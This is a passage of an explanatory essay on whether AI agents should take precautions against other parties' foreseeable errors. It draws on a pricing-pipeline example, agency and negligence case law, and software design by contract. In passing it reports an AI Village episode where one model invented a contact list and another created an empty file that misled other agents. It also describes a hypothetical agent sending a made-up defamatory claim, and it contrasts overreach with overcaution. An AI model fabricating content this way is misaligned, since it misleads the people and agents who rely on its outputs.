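# Should AI agents take precautions against other parties' foreseeable errors?

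## What the question is and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses software tools to take actions, such as editing files, sending messages or booking flights, with some freedom over how it does the job. Agents work alongside people, ordinary programs and other agents, all of which make mistakes. An agent can therefore follow its instructions, stay within its permissions and still contribute to harm by acting on another party's mistake. Often the mistake is of a kind that anyone who knew the system would have expected sooner or later. The question is how far the agent should also expect such mistakes, and how much it should do to limit their effects. This is partly a question of engineering and partly one of what careful conduct requires.

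### Agents, principals and permissions

Most agents of this sort run on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a repeating cycle in which the model plans a step, the software around it carries the step out, and the result goes back to the model as new input. A chatbot without such a cycle can only produce text, and *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) points out that a person then has to interpret the text and act on it. An agent can act before anyone has had a chance to notice a problem.

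A principal is the person, organisation or agent whose instructions an AI agent should follow. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the principal may be a human user, a service or another agent, and the agent may delegate parts of its task to other agents. An agent's formal permissions are the actions it is both technically able and explicitly authorised to take, such as writing to certain folders or spending up to a set amount.

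A pipeline is a chain of agents or programs in which each works on the output of the one before it. Those earlier in the chain are upstream, and those later are downstream. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another. But coding tools already started worker agents for parts of a task, and agents serving different employees could come into contact through shared documents, calendars and code. A mistake can reach an agent that way without anyone sending it a message.

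In a hypothetical example, an agent on a shop's pricing team sends a nightly price file to another team's agent, which has permission to publish any price file it receives. One file in 200 has prices wrong by a factor of 100, as can happen when dollars are confused with cents, and publishing a bad file costs $5,000. The publishing agent could first run a check that costs $0.50 per file and catches 80% of the bad files. The check also wrongly holds 2% of the good files, at a cost of $50 each. These holds are false alarms, meaning that a precaution was triggered when nothing was wrong. With one file a night, there would be a bad file roughly every six or seven months, and the check would produce about seven false alarms a year.

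The publishing agent's permission covers every file, including bad ones. Whoever granted it was deciding what the agent could do without asking, not whether tonight's file is fit to publish. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms. An agent's authority covers what it may do and what it may require of others, while its competencies are the reasoning powers it needs to act wisely, and having one does not guarantee having the other.

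Lawyers dealt with this problem long before software agents existed. Riedl and Desai explain that a principal's instructions never cover everything. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, therefore gives a human agent implied authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. For example, someone told to send a document overnight may choose the courier. Software can be able to act but lack that sense of what is reasonable. Riedl and Desai give the example of a shopping bot that paid $31.43, including taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for a standard of care for developers, gives a more serious example, in which a user lets an agent "send replies autonomously" and the agent makes up a defamatory claim about a third person and sends it. Under the proposal, the user's permission does not excuse the agent's design.

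In both of those cases the agent itself went wrong. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the problem starts with another party. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on accurately, in plain text, to a booking agent, but without a departure city or cabin class. The booking agent assumes the usual case, an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Nothing in the request contradicts that assumption, so the booking goes through, though the agent could have asked for the missing details.

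Permission still carries some weight. A principal may let an agent publish anything because the pricing team already checks its own files, in which case a second check would add little. Or nobody may have considered bad files. The agent may be unable to tell which is the case, and much of the dispute over precautions is about which it should assume by default.

### Whose mistake, and what kind

A foreseeable error is an honest mistake of a kind that experience shows is likely enough to plan for. The agent can foresee the kind of mistake without knowing which night it will happen. If one file in 200 is bad, another bad file will eventually arrive.

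Someone who planted false prices on purpose would pose a different problem, even if the file looked the same on arrival. Honest errors don't adapt to the check, so if it catches 80% of them this year, it should catch about the same share next year, provided the pipeline doesn't change. An attacker who learned of the check would send the sort of file it misses. English lawyers also use this distinction. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement that Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal panel, covers only harms that nobody caused deliberately. According to *AI liability clarified?*, a news report on the statement, misuse by an independent bad actor breaks the chain of causation, so neither the professional who used the AI system nor its developer is liable.

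A bad price file also differs from what security engineers call a confused deputy, where an agent without permission to do something gets an agent with permission to do it. The request itself is improper in that case, whereas the pricing agent is entitled to send its file and only the contents are wrong.

An agent's own error is harder to separate from another party's, because one so often grows out of the other. Reid and colleagues recount an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name instead of replying that there was no list, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days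 searching, while people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. The invented list was another party's error, which Claude Sonnet could have guarded against with a one-line answer, but the empty file was Claude Sonnet's own error. Nobody disputes that an agent should avoid its own errors, but people disagree about how much work it should put into catching those of others.

Whether an agent should take a precaution is a separate question from who deserves blame, or who must pay, when it takes none. Blame depends on moral responsibility, and philosophers disagree about whether a program can bear any. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists both moral responsibility and legal liability as unresolved for harms that no single AI system caused. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) concluded that an AI system has no legal personality under English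 law, so it can neither owe a duty nor incur liability (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). The loss falls on people and companies, and careless users are likely to be liable for harm they could have foreseen. Which people and companies are liable is less settled elsewhere. The taskforce's chair, the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, described the law in both the European Union and the United States as uncertain in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026), and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees gaps, above all around the developers of the models.

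"The agent should check the file" is best read as a standard for the people who train, configure and deploy the agent. They can aim for that behaviour whether or not anyone thinks software can be at fault for failing to check.

### Other parties, and what an agent can do about them

The pricing agent is upstream of the publishing agent. Downstream agents can err too. For example, an agent that emails special offers to customers might treat a draft price as final. Users leave things out, as the contractor's chatbot did on the contractor's behalf. A tool such as a currency converter may return a stale rate. Errors can also come from strangers, such as customers and other companies' agents, whom nobody in the shop supervises.

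How far an agent should trust each of these depends partly on its role. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, separates principals from all other sources of input, which include other people, other agents, and material such as documents and tool results. The same agent can be in either group. When one Claude model hands out tasks to others, it is their principal, but the results they send back to it are information without authority. On that view, the publishing agent has to accept that the pricing team has the authority to write the price file, but not that the prices in it are correct.

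Anthropic also suggests that Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool "unless there's clear evidence it is faulty", and should be more sceptical of unreliable websites. Lawyers would call evidence of a fault "notice", meaning a fact that shows, or should show, that another party is not doing its part. A kettle priced at $3,000 would be notice to anyone who read the file. It is harder to say whether it is notice to an agent that publishes files without opening them, and that depends on whether the agent should have looked.

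A precaution is a step that makes another party's error less likely to cause harm. The publishing agent could check tonight's prices against last night's, wait an hour in case the pricing team withdraws the file, or keep the old file ready to restore. It could also warn the pricing team that the numbers look odd, or correct the file by dividing every price by 100.

These steps work at different moments. Reid and colleagues separate controls that prevent a failure from controls that limit the damage once it is under way, and they put rollback and cancellation windows in the latter group. They also note that once an action has crossed into another organisation, the one that started it cannot reverse it alone. Restoring last night's file, for example, does not undo the sale to a customer who has already bought a television for $6. Other agents make reversal harder. Dignum and Dignum (2025),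 in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, point out that these agents may act on an unwanted result before the user sees it, which may be many steps later, and someone then has to work out which actions to undo. A check or a short delay before publication avoids that work, but it also slows publication on every night when the file is correct.

Correction differs from the other precautions because the agent replaces somebody else's judgment with its own, which could be wrong. The prices may really be in another currency, for example. Similarly, under Anthropic's document, a Claude model that is fixing one bug should point out other bugs it notices, "but not necessarily fix" them. An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what its principals asked for or would accept, even if its permissions allow the action. An agent is overcautious when it takes precautions whose burden is greater than the harm they prevent.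 An agent that held every file until a person approved it might be overcautious without overreaching.

### Three answers

Under the reliance rule, the agent may assume that others will do their part until it sees signs that they will not, so it publishes the file unless something looks wrong. Under the anticipation rule, it guards against others' common errors wherever the precaution is worth the burden, which on the figures above means running the check every night. The remaining answer is to rely on system safeguards, which engineers build into the platform or pipeline so that protection does not depend on the agent's judgment. In this example, no file could reach the shop without passing a test.

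People who favour different answers may simply disagree about whether precautions work. The example assumes that the check catches 80% of bad files, but in a real pipeline somebody has to measure that rate, and an agent checking another agent's work may miss the same errors. People may also disagree about the downsides of precautions, such as false alarms, which are easy to overlook when the subject is safety. Anthropic says that an unhelpful response is never automatically the safe one.

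Even a cheap and accurate check could do less good than expected if others changed their behaviour in response. A pricing team that knows the publishing agent will catch its slips has less reason to look for them, so the error rate might rise above one in 200. Disputes about how far an agent may go are as much about authority as about results. Someone could welcome an agent that held the file and sent a warning but object strongly to one that rewrote the prices. And when a bad file gets through, somebody has to bear the $5,000 loss. The pricing team made the error, and the publishing team's agent let it pass. Comparative negligence, a legal rule for such cases, divides a loss between careless parties according to their shares of fault.

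## The case for relying on others until something looks wrong

Courts have applied a form of the reliance rule to people for over a century. Under North Carolina's model jury instruction, N.C.P.I.-Civil's *Negligence Issue* (1994), a person ordinarily has no duty to anticipate other people's negligence, meaning their failure to take reasonable care. In the absence of "anything which gives or should give notice to the contrary", a person may act on the assumption that others will be careful and follow safety laws. That right ends when the circumstances would warn a reasonable person otherwise, and the person must then take as much care as a prudent person would in the same position.

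Under a similar New Mexico instruction, NMOneSource's *Right to assume driver will obey the law*, a driver may assume that another driver will obey the law until they see, or with ordinary care should have seen, that the other driver will not do so "or is unable to avoid a collision". The last condition can apply even when the other driver is careful, for example if their car is sliding on ice. Notice can therefore concern what another party is able to do, as well as how carefully that party is behaving.

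Neither instruction helps someone who never looked. In *Penland v. Green* (1976), the Supreme Court of North Carolina considered how much looking the law requires. A woman pulled out of a factory's private driveway and collided with a car that one witness put at 65 or 70 miles per hour. The other driver argued that she had to give way to every approaching vehicle, even one whose speed she could not have known. The court replied that she had to look when looking would do some good, see what there was to see, and wait until a prudent person would have thought it safe to go, but that the law did not demand omniscience.

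On that reasoning, an agent that publishes price files without opening them does less than the reliance rule requires. If a glance at the file would show a kettle priced at $3,000, the agent has notice of the error even if it never looked. But when the file looks normal, the rule does not require the agent to compare every price with last night's.

### When the other party is visibly breaking the rules

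In 2005 a woman in Surrey, British Columbia, rolled past a stop sign to turn left across a main road, where an oncoming driver had the right of way. He was 350 feet away when her car began to enter his lane. He kept his speed and changed lanes about 100 feet from the junction to get round her, but she kept creeping forward and he hit the side of her car. BC Injury Law's *Can A Driver Be At Fault For A BC Car Crash* quotes much of the appeal judgment, *Salaam v. Abramovic* (2010). The trial judge had put all the blame on her, because the other driver could assume that she would look and give way, but the Court of Appeal put 25% of it on him.

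The appeal judges accepted most of what the driver said about the law. They wrote, in a paragraph reproduced by the legal research company Alexi, that a driver with the right of way will not typically be liable and may generally assume that others will obey the rules. They encouraged defensive driving, which allows for other people's mistakes, but said that it is not necessarily the legal standard of care. A driver is not negligent just for failing to take extraordinary steps.

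The 350 feet counted against him because she had been breaking the rules almost from the moment he saw her, and the judges thought that a reasonable driver would have prepared to stop or given her plenty of room. They contrasted this with an earlier case, *Pacheco v. Robinson* (1993), in which a driver turned left into somebody's path without warning and bore all of the fault.

The judges also relied on a test from *Walker v. Brownlee*, a 1952 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada. Under that test, a driver who ignored a duty to give way can shift part of the blame only by proving that the other driver noticed, or should have noticed, the failure to give way and then had enough time to avoid the crash. A publishing agent usually has the time that drivers often lack, because it can hold a price file for a few minutes. An agent that sees a warning sign and publishes anyway therefore has less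 excuse than most drivers.

Having the right of way is like having formal permission. Steinberg (2010), in *Case Comment*, quotes the court's explanation that traffic rules cannot cover every situation, and that road users must take reasonable care even when others have failed to give way. The driver had the right of way but was still careless to insist on it.

### Flax beside the railway

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Le Roy Fibre Company v. Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway* (1914) went further in favour of reliance. The company, which made tow, a coarse fibre, from flax straw in Minnesota, kept about 230 stacks of the straw on its own land, about 70 to 85 feet from the railway track. On a windy day, a passing engine threw out large quantities of sparks and live cinders, one stack caught fire, and all of the straw burned. A jury found that the engine's driver had been careless, but also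 that the company had been careless to keep straw so close to the track, so under the law of the time the company recovered nothing.

The Supreme Court held that, on those facts, the jury should not have considered whether the company had been careful. The company had to protect its straw only from the dangers of a carefully run railway. Justice McKenna, writing for the majority, reasoned that the company had used its own land lawfully, and that if it also had to guard against carelessly run engines, the railway's wrongdoing would reduce its neighbour's rights. He could not see where such limits would end, and asked whether they would also apply to houses, which can catch fire too, and to farms that people began to cultivate after the railway was built.

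Justice Holmes, joined by the Chief Justice, agreed that people may generally assume that their neighbours will not be negligent, but he thought it mattered how close the flax was to the track. Even a well-run engine throws some sparks, and it is very hard to tell afterwards whether a given spark came from carelessness. If the flax was so close that a prudently managed train would probably have set it alight, Holmes would have denied its owner any payment, however carelessly the crew had behaved. He thought that five feet was obviously too near, that half a mile was obviously far enough, and that a jury should decide whether 70 feet was too near.

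The case supports the publishing agent less than it first appears. The flax company put only its own straw at risk, and McKenna assumed that people must not use their property in ways that injure others. An agent that publishes a bad file causes a loss to the shop, and perhaps to customers, who may have relied on the agent to get prices right.

The majority's own rule raises a further difficulty, because McKenna's argument covers only other people's wrongs. A pricing team could take every reasonable care and still send one bad file in 200. Such a mistake is more like the ordinary sparks from a well-run engine, which both McKenna and Holmes expected the flax company to deal with.

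### The German principle of trust

German courts have developed the same idea in more detail, under the name *Vertrauensgrundsatz*, or principle of trust. A road user who follows the rules may trust others to follow them and need not prepare for every conceivable breach. As in *Salaam*, this trust ends when someone is visibly misbehaving. Drivers who break the rules themselves generally cannot invoke the principle.

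Children are an exception to the principle. Germany's road traffic regulations require drivers to take special care around children, older people and people who need help, by slowing down and being ready to brake. This applies even if the driver has seen nothing wrong with how a particular child is behaving, because children in general do unpredictable things near roads. German courts have also refused to apply the principle to breaches so common that a sensible driver has to expect them.

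The principle has spread to other shared work, including surgery. A surgeon and an anaesthetist may normally trust each other to work competently, unless one sees the other make a mistake. A senior doctor has to supervise a trainee more closely. By analogy, an agent could rely more on another team's established agent than on a worker agent it had just started and whose task it had defined. Nobody has settled whether today's agents are more like the anaesthetist or the trainee, and the answer probably differs from task to task.

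### Contracts between pieces of software

Programmers have their own version of the reliance rule. In the 1980s Bertrand Meyer, the designer of the programming language Eiffel, proposed a method called design by contract. Large programs consist of many small routines that call one another, and Meyer's method attaches two kinds of condition to each routine. A precondition must be true when another part of the program calls the routine, and the caller is responsible for making it true. A postcondition must be true when the routine finishes, provided the precondition was met. A square-root routine, for example, might have the precondition that the input is not negative and the postcondition that the answer is correct to six decimal places. If a caller passes in minus four, the routine does not have to satisfy the postcondition.

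Each condition is therefore the responsibility of only one side. In *Object-Oriented Software Construction*, Meyer concluded that a routine should never test its own precondition. This went against defensive programming, the common habit of having every routine check whatever it receives. Meyer argued that a large system would end up with thousands of these checks, each of which is more code to write, run and maintain, and can contain mistakes of its own. He thought complexity was the main threat to reliable software and that redundant checks added to it. When both sides partly check a condition, it is also hard to know which one should have caught the error.

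A contract for the price file might require every price to be in dollars and between half and double last night's price. The pricing agent would have to ensure that the file met these requirements, and the publishing agent would publish it without checking them again.

Meyer limited contracts to dealings between one piece of software and another. Data from people or the outside world needs checking where it enters, because a person at a keyboard has not agreed to any precondition. An agent that runs on a language model fits neither case well. It is software, but its output varies in ways its designers cannot fully specify, more as a person's typing does. Its guarantee that prices are in dollars is less reliable than the same guarantee from a thoroughly tested conventional program.

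Relying on others also requires someone to have written down the conditions under which their work can be trusted. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996, after guidance software reused from the older Ariane 4 converted a number to a format too small to hold it. Engineers had left that step unprotected because the number could never grow that large on Ariane 4. Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Meyer argued in 1997 that the real error was reusing the routine without stating that limit as a precondition, which left the people planning the new flight with nothing to check against. In many agent pipelines nobody has written down such conditions, and the agents rely on guesses about what the others have promised.

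### Why anyone would want this rule

One reason to rely on others is that it keeps an agent's behavior predictable. The judges in *Salaam* quoted Lord Atkinson's remark from a 1908 case that street traffic would be impossible if drivers did not more or less assume that others would observe the rules. A driver who brakes at green lights in case somebody is running the red surprises the car behind. Similarly, if a publishing agent holds some files on its own judgment, the people who planned a sale for Friday morning can no longer count on the prices being published. Anthropic says that checking in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks makes Claude annoying and less useful.

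Division of labour is another reason to rely on others. The pricing team knows what a kettle should cost, so it can probably catch a wrong price more easily than anyone downstream. Barnes and McCool, in *Reasonable Care in Tort Law*, quote an example from the economist Steven Shavell, in which one party could have prevented an accident at a cost of 10 and the victim could have prevented it at a cost of 20. Shavell suspected that a court that knew those figures would rightly decline to blame the victim. If each party assumes the others are doing their part, only the party with the lowest cost takes the precaution. The savings grow with the length of the chain. Ten agents that each check only their own work make ten checks, but they make another 45 if each also rechecks the work of every agent upstream.

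In 1994, Barnes and McCool doubted that this settles the matter. The economists assume that the other party is already behaving as it should, but in the cases that reach court, it was not. Barnes and McCool found many judgments that imposed a duty to correct for other people's negligence, even in places where judges say no such duty exists. They concluded that "no duty" can only mean that taking no precaution was reasonable in some cases. If they are right, the reliance rule is a good summary of how such cases often come out, but a high enough error rate or an easy enough precaution could change the outcome.

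Anthropic also relies on a division of labour. It says Claude may reasonably trust programming tools until there is clear evidence of a fault, which is close to the North Carolina instruction. It accepts that Claude will sometimes misjudge requests in grey areas, but says Claude need not act as if it were "the last line of defense against potential misuse", because Anthropic and the companies that deploy Claude have their own safeguards. Anthropic also suggests that when someone gives false context to get help, at least part of the responsibility for the harm shifts to that person.

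Both of those points are about people who might misuse Claude, so applying them to honest mistakes extends them. The extension works in some pipelines. If the shop's website already rejects any file in which prices have changed a hundredfold, the publishing agent has as good a reason to relax as Claude has in a grey area. But Anthropic's reassurance depends on the other safeguards existing. Companies build defences against misuse because they expect it, and quite possibly nobody has built one against a pricing team that confuses dollars with cents.

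### Whether it is fair to make careful parties do more

Many people would feel that the pricing team's mistakes are the pricing team's problem. Barnes and McCool compare careless people to polluters, who burden others in pursuing their own goals, and think it natural to resent cleaning up after the careless. The philosopher Liam Murphy developed a general argument of this kind about the duty to help people in need in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). Suppose that famine relief would succeed if every well-off person gave $100, but most give nothing. Someone who has given $100 could do more good by giving $1,000. Murphy argued that morality does not require this, because helping is a shared project, and a person's fair share should not grow when others fail to do theirs.

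Applied to the pipeline, the argument would be that the publishing agent's share of the work is to promptly and accurately publish whatever it receives, and that it should not have to do the pricing team's neglected checking too.

A familiar reply to Murphy involves two children drowning in a pond and two adults who could each save one. If one adult walks away, most people think the other should save both children, assuming this is safe and easy. The rescuer has a fair complaint against the adult who left, but that is no reason to let a child drown. The shop's customers are in a similar position to the second child. They didn't cause the pricing team's mistake, and arguing over whose job it was to catch it does not help them. Besides, Murphy's argument limits how much people must do to *help*. The agent itself publishes the wrong price, and limits on the duty to help others do not obviously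 extend to harm that one's own actions contribute to.

An agent's principals, not the agent itself, pay for its checks. If one company runs both agents, the cost comes out of the same budget either way, so it is hard to see who has been wronged. If the agents belong to different companies, one company may be paying for the other's sloppiness and may be encouraging more of it. That gives it good grounds to ask for payment or a better contract, but it is a weaker reason to let the bad file through in the meantime.

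### When the agent knows only the error rate

The reliance rule is easiest to apply when there is either a plain warning sign or no reason for concern. The publishing agent's case falls between the two. It has opened tonight's file and seen nothing odd, but it knows that one file in 200 is bad. Someone has to decide whether knowing that error rate counts as notice.

There is a good argument that general knowledge of other people's errors is not enough to end a driver's right to rely on them. Everybody knows that some drivers run stop signs. If that were enough, every driver would be on notice at every junction, and the right would never apply. North Carolina's instruction refers to the circumstances "existing at the time", which suggests that the reason for caution must come from the particular occasion. In *Pacheco*, the British Columbia Court of Appeal likewise said that the mere presence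 of a left-turning car does not oblige the driver with priority to take extra care.

Yet judges in the same province have also given weight to general knowledge of how people behave. In another appeal, which BC Injury Law quotes, a driver with priority was crossing a junction and could not see whether the lane beside the kerb was empty. The court said that drivers with priority cannot ignore the unfortunate fact that others disregard their obligations, and that this driver had to proceed with some caution. General knowledge was not enough by itself, but it counted once something blocked the driver's view. Many pipeline errors are similarly hidden. If a file lists wholesale prices where retail prices should be, every figure can look plausible, and the agent will not find the error by glancing at the file.

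The agent also has more specific knowledge than a driver, who meets a stranger at each junction and knows only how drivers behave on average. The publishing agent receives files from the same team every night, and the one-in-200 rate is that team's own record, so it should expect about five bad files over 1,000 nights. Anthropic recommends that Claude think about user requests in a similar way, by imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them, because its decisions are more like policies than individual choices. Anthropic adds that some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to cause harm. This too is advice about misuse, but the same arithmetic applies to mistakes, so an agent that adopts a policy of publishing every normal-looking file is deciding to let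 some bad ones through.

Putting numbers on notice makes the problem sharper. Before any check, the chance that tonight's file is bad is 0.5%. Suppose that the agent runs the check from the earlier example, which catches 80% of bad files and wrongly holds 2% of good ones. If the file passes, the chance that it is bad falls to about 0.1%. If the check raises an alarm, the chance is

(0.005 × 0.8) ÷ (0.005 × 0.8 + 0.995 × 0.02) ≈ 17%.

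So even after an alarm, which almost anyone would call notice, the file is probably fine. Notice must therefore mean something like "an error is likely enough, given the stakes, to justify another look", rather than "an error is more likely than not". But then it is hard to explain why a 17% chance of error should always qualify and a 0.5% chance never should. A defender of the reliance rule who accepts this is much closer to accepting the anticipation rule.

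The defender could answer that the line can be drawn in advance. Holmes thought the law might eventually settle on an exact safe distance between flax and railway tracks, and the people who run a pipeline could likewise set an error rate above which an agent must stop relying on a partner. Below that rate, the agent would publish anything that looked normal, and everyone could plan around that. The threshold would have to depend on the damage an error could do, so somebody would still have to weigh the trade-offs, but they would do it once for the whole pipeline instead of leaving the agent to do it every night. Where nobody has set a threshold, an agent that knows about the one-in-200 rate can ask its principals whether anyone else is checking the files.

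## The case for guarding against common mistakes

Driving instructors teach a version of the anticipation rule called defensive driving. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, launched a driver safety course in 1964, according to NTSI's *What is defensive driving*. The University of Delaware's *Defensive Driving* quotes the Council's definition, under which a defensive driver tries to prevent deaths, delays and expense whatever the road is like and whatever other people do.

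A course from the training company Skillport teaches defensive drivers to size up the traffic at least 15 seconds ahead, which is about a quarter of a mile at 60 miles per hour. They also keep empty space around the car and make sure they always have somewhere to go if the car alongside swerves. They do this even when nothing looks wrong. They leave a gap behind every car, including those with careful drivers, because some car will eventually brake hard and nobody can tell which. A publishing agent would be taking a similar precaution if it kept the previous night's price file ready to restore every night.

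The Council also calls a collision preventable if the driver failed to do everything reasonable to avoid it, whoever was legally at fault. Someone who drives through a green light and hits a car that ran the red may therefore owe no damages and still have had a preventable collision. Under this doctrine, having the right of way does not make a collision acceptable, though whether the training reduces crashes is an empirical question.

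### Follies that experience shows to be common

The judges in *Salaam* encouraged defensive driving but declined to make it the legal standard. Some English judges had already gone further. In the 1940s Annie Upson was crossing Baker Street in London against the lights when a bus hit her. A taxi that had stopped with its wheels just on the crossing had hidden her from the bus, which was coming up on its outside. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld her damages in *London Passenger Transport Board v. Upson* (1949). Commercial Motor's *L.T.E. Loses Lords Appeal on Crossings* explained that the decision rested largely on a regulation that required drivers to approach a crossing slowly enough to stop unless they could see that nobody was on it, even when the lights were in their favour.

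Several of the judges also discussed ordinary carelessness, in passages quoted by the Supreme Court of Canada in *British Columbia Electric Railway Company Limited v. Ernest Farrer* (1955). In the court below, Lord Greene had said the bus driver could assume that pedestrians would show common sense and wait for the lights. Lord Uthwatt disagreed, saying that a driver need not anticipate "folly in all its forms" but may not ignore what experience teaches about its common forms. Lord du Parcq thought drivers could never rule out behaviour that experience and common sense showed was likely. The bus driver had admitted in evidence that Londoners habitually crossed against the lights.

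Lord Uthwatt added that he did not need to decide whether the driver had been negligent, so his famous remark carries less authority than readers might assume. Lord du Parcq, however, thought the driver's knowledge of the habit and the taxi blocking his view were enough to support a finding of negligence even without the regulation.

That comes close to answering whether a known error rate counts as notice. The driver could not see Mrs Upson and knew only that people often did what she was doing and that somebody might be behind the taxi. A publishing agent is in a similar position if it knows that one file in 200 is bad and that a list of wholesale prices would look normal.

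In a British parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1949), one speaker objected to the decision because nobody had suggested that the driver was speeding or in any way to blame. Commercial Motor's *Safety Run Wild* (1959) attacked another ruling against London's buses, calling it an "intolerable burden" to have to anticipate the folly of others and predicting that main-road traffic would come to a halt. Traffic did not halt, but the worry about the burden was reasonable, and a defender of the anticipation rule has to say where the duty ends.

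In *Grant v. Sun Shipping* (1948), Lord du Parcq said that a prudent person guards against other people's negligence when experience shows it to be common, but he suggested one limit. According to the summary in Lloyd's Law Reports, a dock labourer came back from lunch to find his deck in darkness. Ship repairers had uncovered a hatch and then finished for the day. The labourer walked towards a cluster of lamps lying face down on the far side and fell through the open hatch. Lord du Parcq would not call a workman careless for assuming that others had followed safety regulations that a ship's officers could be expected to enforce strictly. Strict enforcement makes a mistake less common, so there is less reason to plan for it.

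Judges have applied the same reasoning to those who run roads and workplaces. In *Rider v Rider* (1973), the English Court of Appeal held that a highway authority must provide for ordinary drivers, including those who make the mistakes that experience shows are likely. In *Lyon v Don Brothers Buist and Co* (1944), a Scottish judge said that employers should anticipate a good deal of behaviour from workers that falls short of "staid, prudent, well-regulated conduct".

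### Mistakes that an agent sets up for others

An American case extends the argument to mistakes that others make after one's own action. One night in 1976, Elizabeth Hemingway moved into the fast lane of a Salt Lake City road, reached about 50 miles per hour, and after about 600 feet stopped abruptly to wait to turn left. Lisa Watters, just behind her, managed to stop, but Clayton Querry, behind Watters, was not paying attention and hit Watters's car. The trial judge told the jury that if a later driver should have noticed and avoided a danger, the driver who created it was not a legal cause of the crash. The jury found that Hemingway had been careless but had not caused the collision.

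In *Watters v. Querry* (1978), the Utah Supreme Court ordered a new trial. The court accepted that a careful person may usually rely on others to be careful until something gives warning, but said this "is not always true." The more basic test was whether Hemingway should have foreseen that she was exposing others to an unreasonable risk, including the risk of someone else's negligence. A jury could reasonably decide that, on a fast road with that much traffic, she should have expected some driver behind her to be briefly inattentive. The court left that decision to the new jury.

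An agent can do what Hemingway did. Suppose the pricing agent changes the dates in a shared file from American to British order, as its instructions allow. The new dates are correct, but the agent can expect that some program that uses the file will read 3/4 as 4 March instead of 3 April and start a sale a month early. Announcing the change a week ahead, or writing out the month's name, would prevent most of those mistakes with almost no effort.

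Courts that accept this reasoning still set limits. In the English Court of Appeal's *Armsden v Kent Police* (2009), a police driver on an emergency call came round a bend at about 93 miles per hour, with blue lights but no siren, and hit a car pulling out of a side road about 100 metres further on. The trial judge blamed the police driver alone, partly for assuming that the other driver had seen him. The appeal judges thought he could assume she would keep looking his way before she moved. They still held him partly responsible because his speed would have made it very hard to avoid even a car that had entered the junction before he came into view. He had to drive slowly enough to allow for a driver who had done nothing wrong, and the lower speed would also have reduced the danger from a careless one.

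### Why permission does not prove care

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010) is an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. Under section 14, someone who breaks a safety statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was meant to prevent the type of accident that resulted and to protect people like the victim. Under section 16, obeying a statute is evidence of care, but a court can still find someone negligent if a reasonable person would have done more.

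The Supreme Court of Canada has held a pedestrian partly responsible for failing to guard against a bus driver's mistake. In 1952, Ernest Farrer was waiting to cross a busy junction when he glanced left and saw a bus at its stop, facing a green light. Some seconds later his own signal changed to "Walk", and he stepped off the kerb without looking left again. The bus, which had entered the junction just as the yellow light was ending or after it had turned red, knocked him down. Four of the five judges put a fifth of the blame on Farrer. Justice Estey reasoned that the city's by-law imposed an absolute duty on drivers to stop at a red light but only permitted pedestrians to walk. Justice Rand added that such rules describe the normal course of conduct, and that individuals must sometimes take reasonable precautions of their own as well.

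An agent's permission to publish is like the "Walk" signal, which gave Farrer no information about the bus.

Justice Cartwright dissented. He would have let stand the trial judge's view that Farrer did not have to take a second look, because that was an extraordinary precaution. Justice Locke agreed with the majority about Farrer. But if anything in *Upson* conflicted with Lord Atkinson's remark that traffic depends on people assuming that others will obey the rules, he wanted Canadian courts to follow Lord Atkinson.

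The weight a permission deserves depends on what the person who gave it was deciding. In *Ryan v. Victoria* (1999), quoted in Alexi's *What is the standard of care required by the courts*, a motorcyclist's tyre caught in the gap beside a railway track along a city street. The railway had obeyed the regulations on its tracks, but the Supreme Court of Canada still found it negligent. The judges said that obeying a statute is more likely to be enough when the statute specifies exactly how to do something and which precautions to take than when it leaves those choices open. Geistfeld (2023) argues that American courts follow a similar principle across several doctrines, in which the important question is whether the statute rests on a policy decision that bears on the claim.

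An instruction to "publish any file the pricing team sends" leaves almost every decision to the agent, so following it is weak evidence of care. The agent has a much better defence if it follows an instruction to "publish by 6 a.m. without checking the prices, because the website rejects bad files", since its principals have then decided against that specific precaution. Under Section 16 of the Restatement, people also don't have to break a statute in order to be careful. By analogy, an agent would not be careless for leaving out a check that its principals had forbidden, though it could still warn them.

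Courts disagree about how much obeying the rules should count, even as evidence. Wittlin writes in *Evidence of Compliance* that American juries in product defect cases have traditionally been allowed to hear that a product met safety standards but need not treat this as decisive. In late 2023, Pennsylvania's highest court broadly barred such evidence from these cases.

### Learned Hand's test

The best-known attempt to say how much care is enough came out of a similar accident on the water. In January 1944, workers from a tug in New York Harbor were moving barges on a windy day. They adjusted the ropes that held a barge called the *Anna C* to its pier and then cast off another line. The *Anna C* broke loose with five other barges and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but the man in charge of the barge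 had left 21 hours earlier, and nobody was on board to notice the leak. The barge tipped over, lost its cargo of flour and sank.

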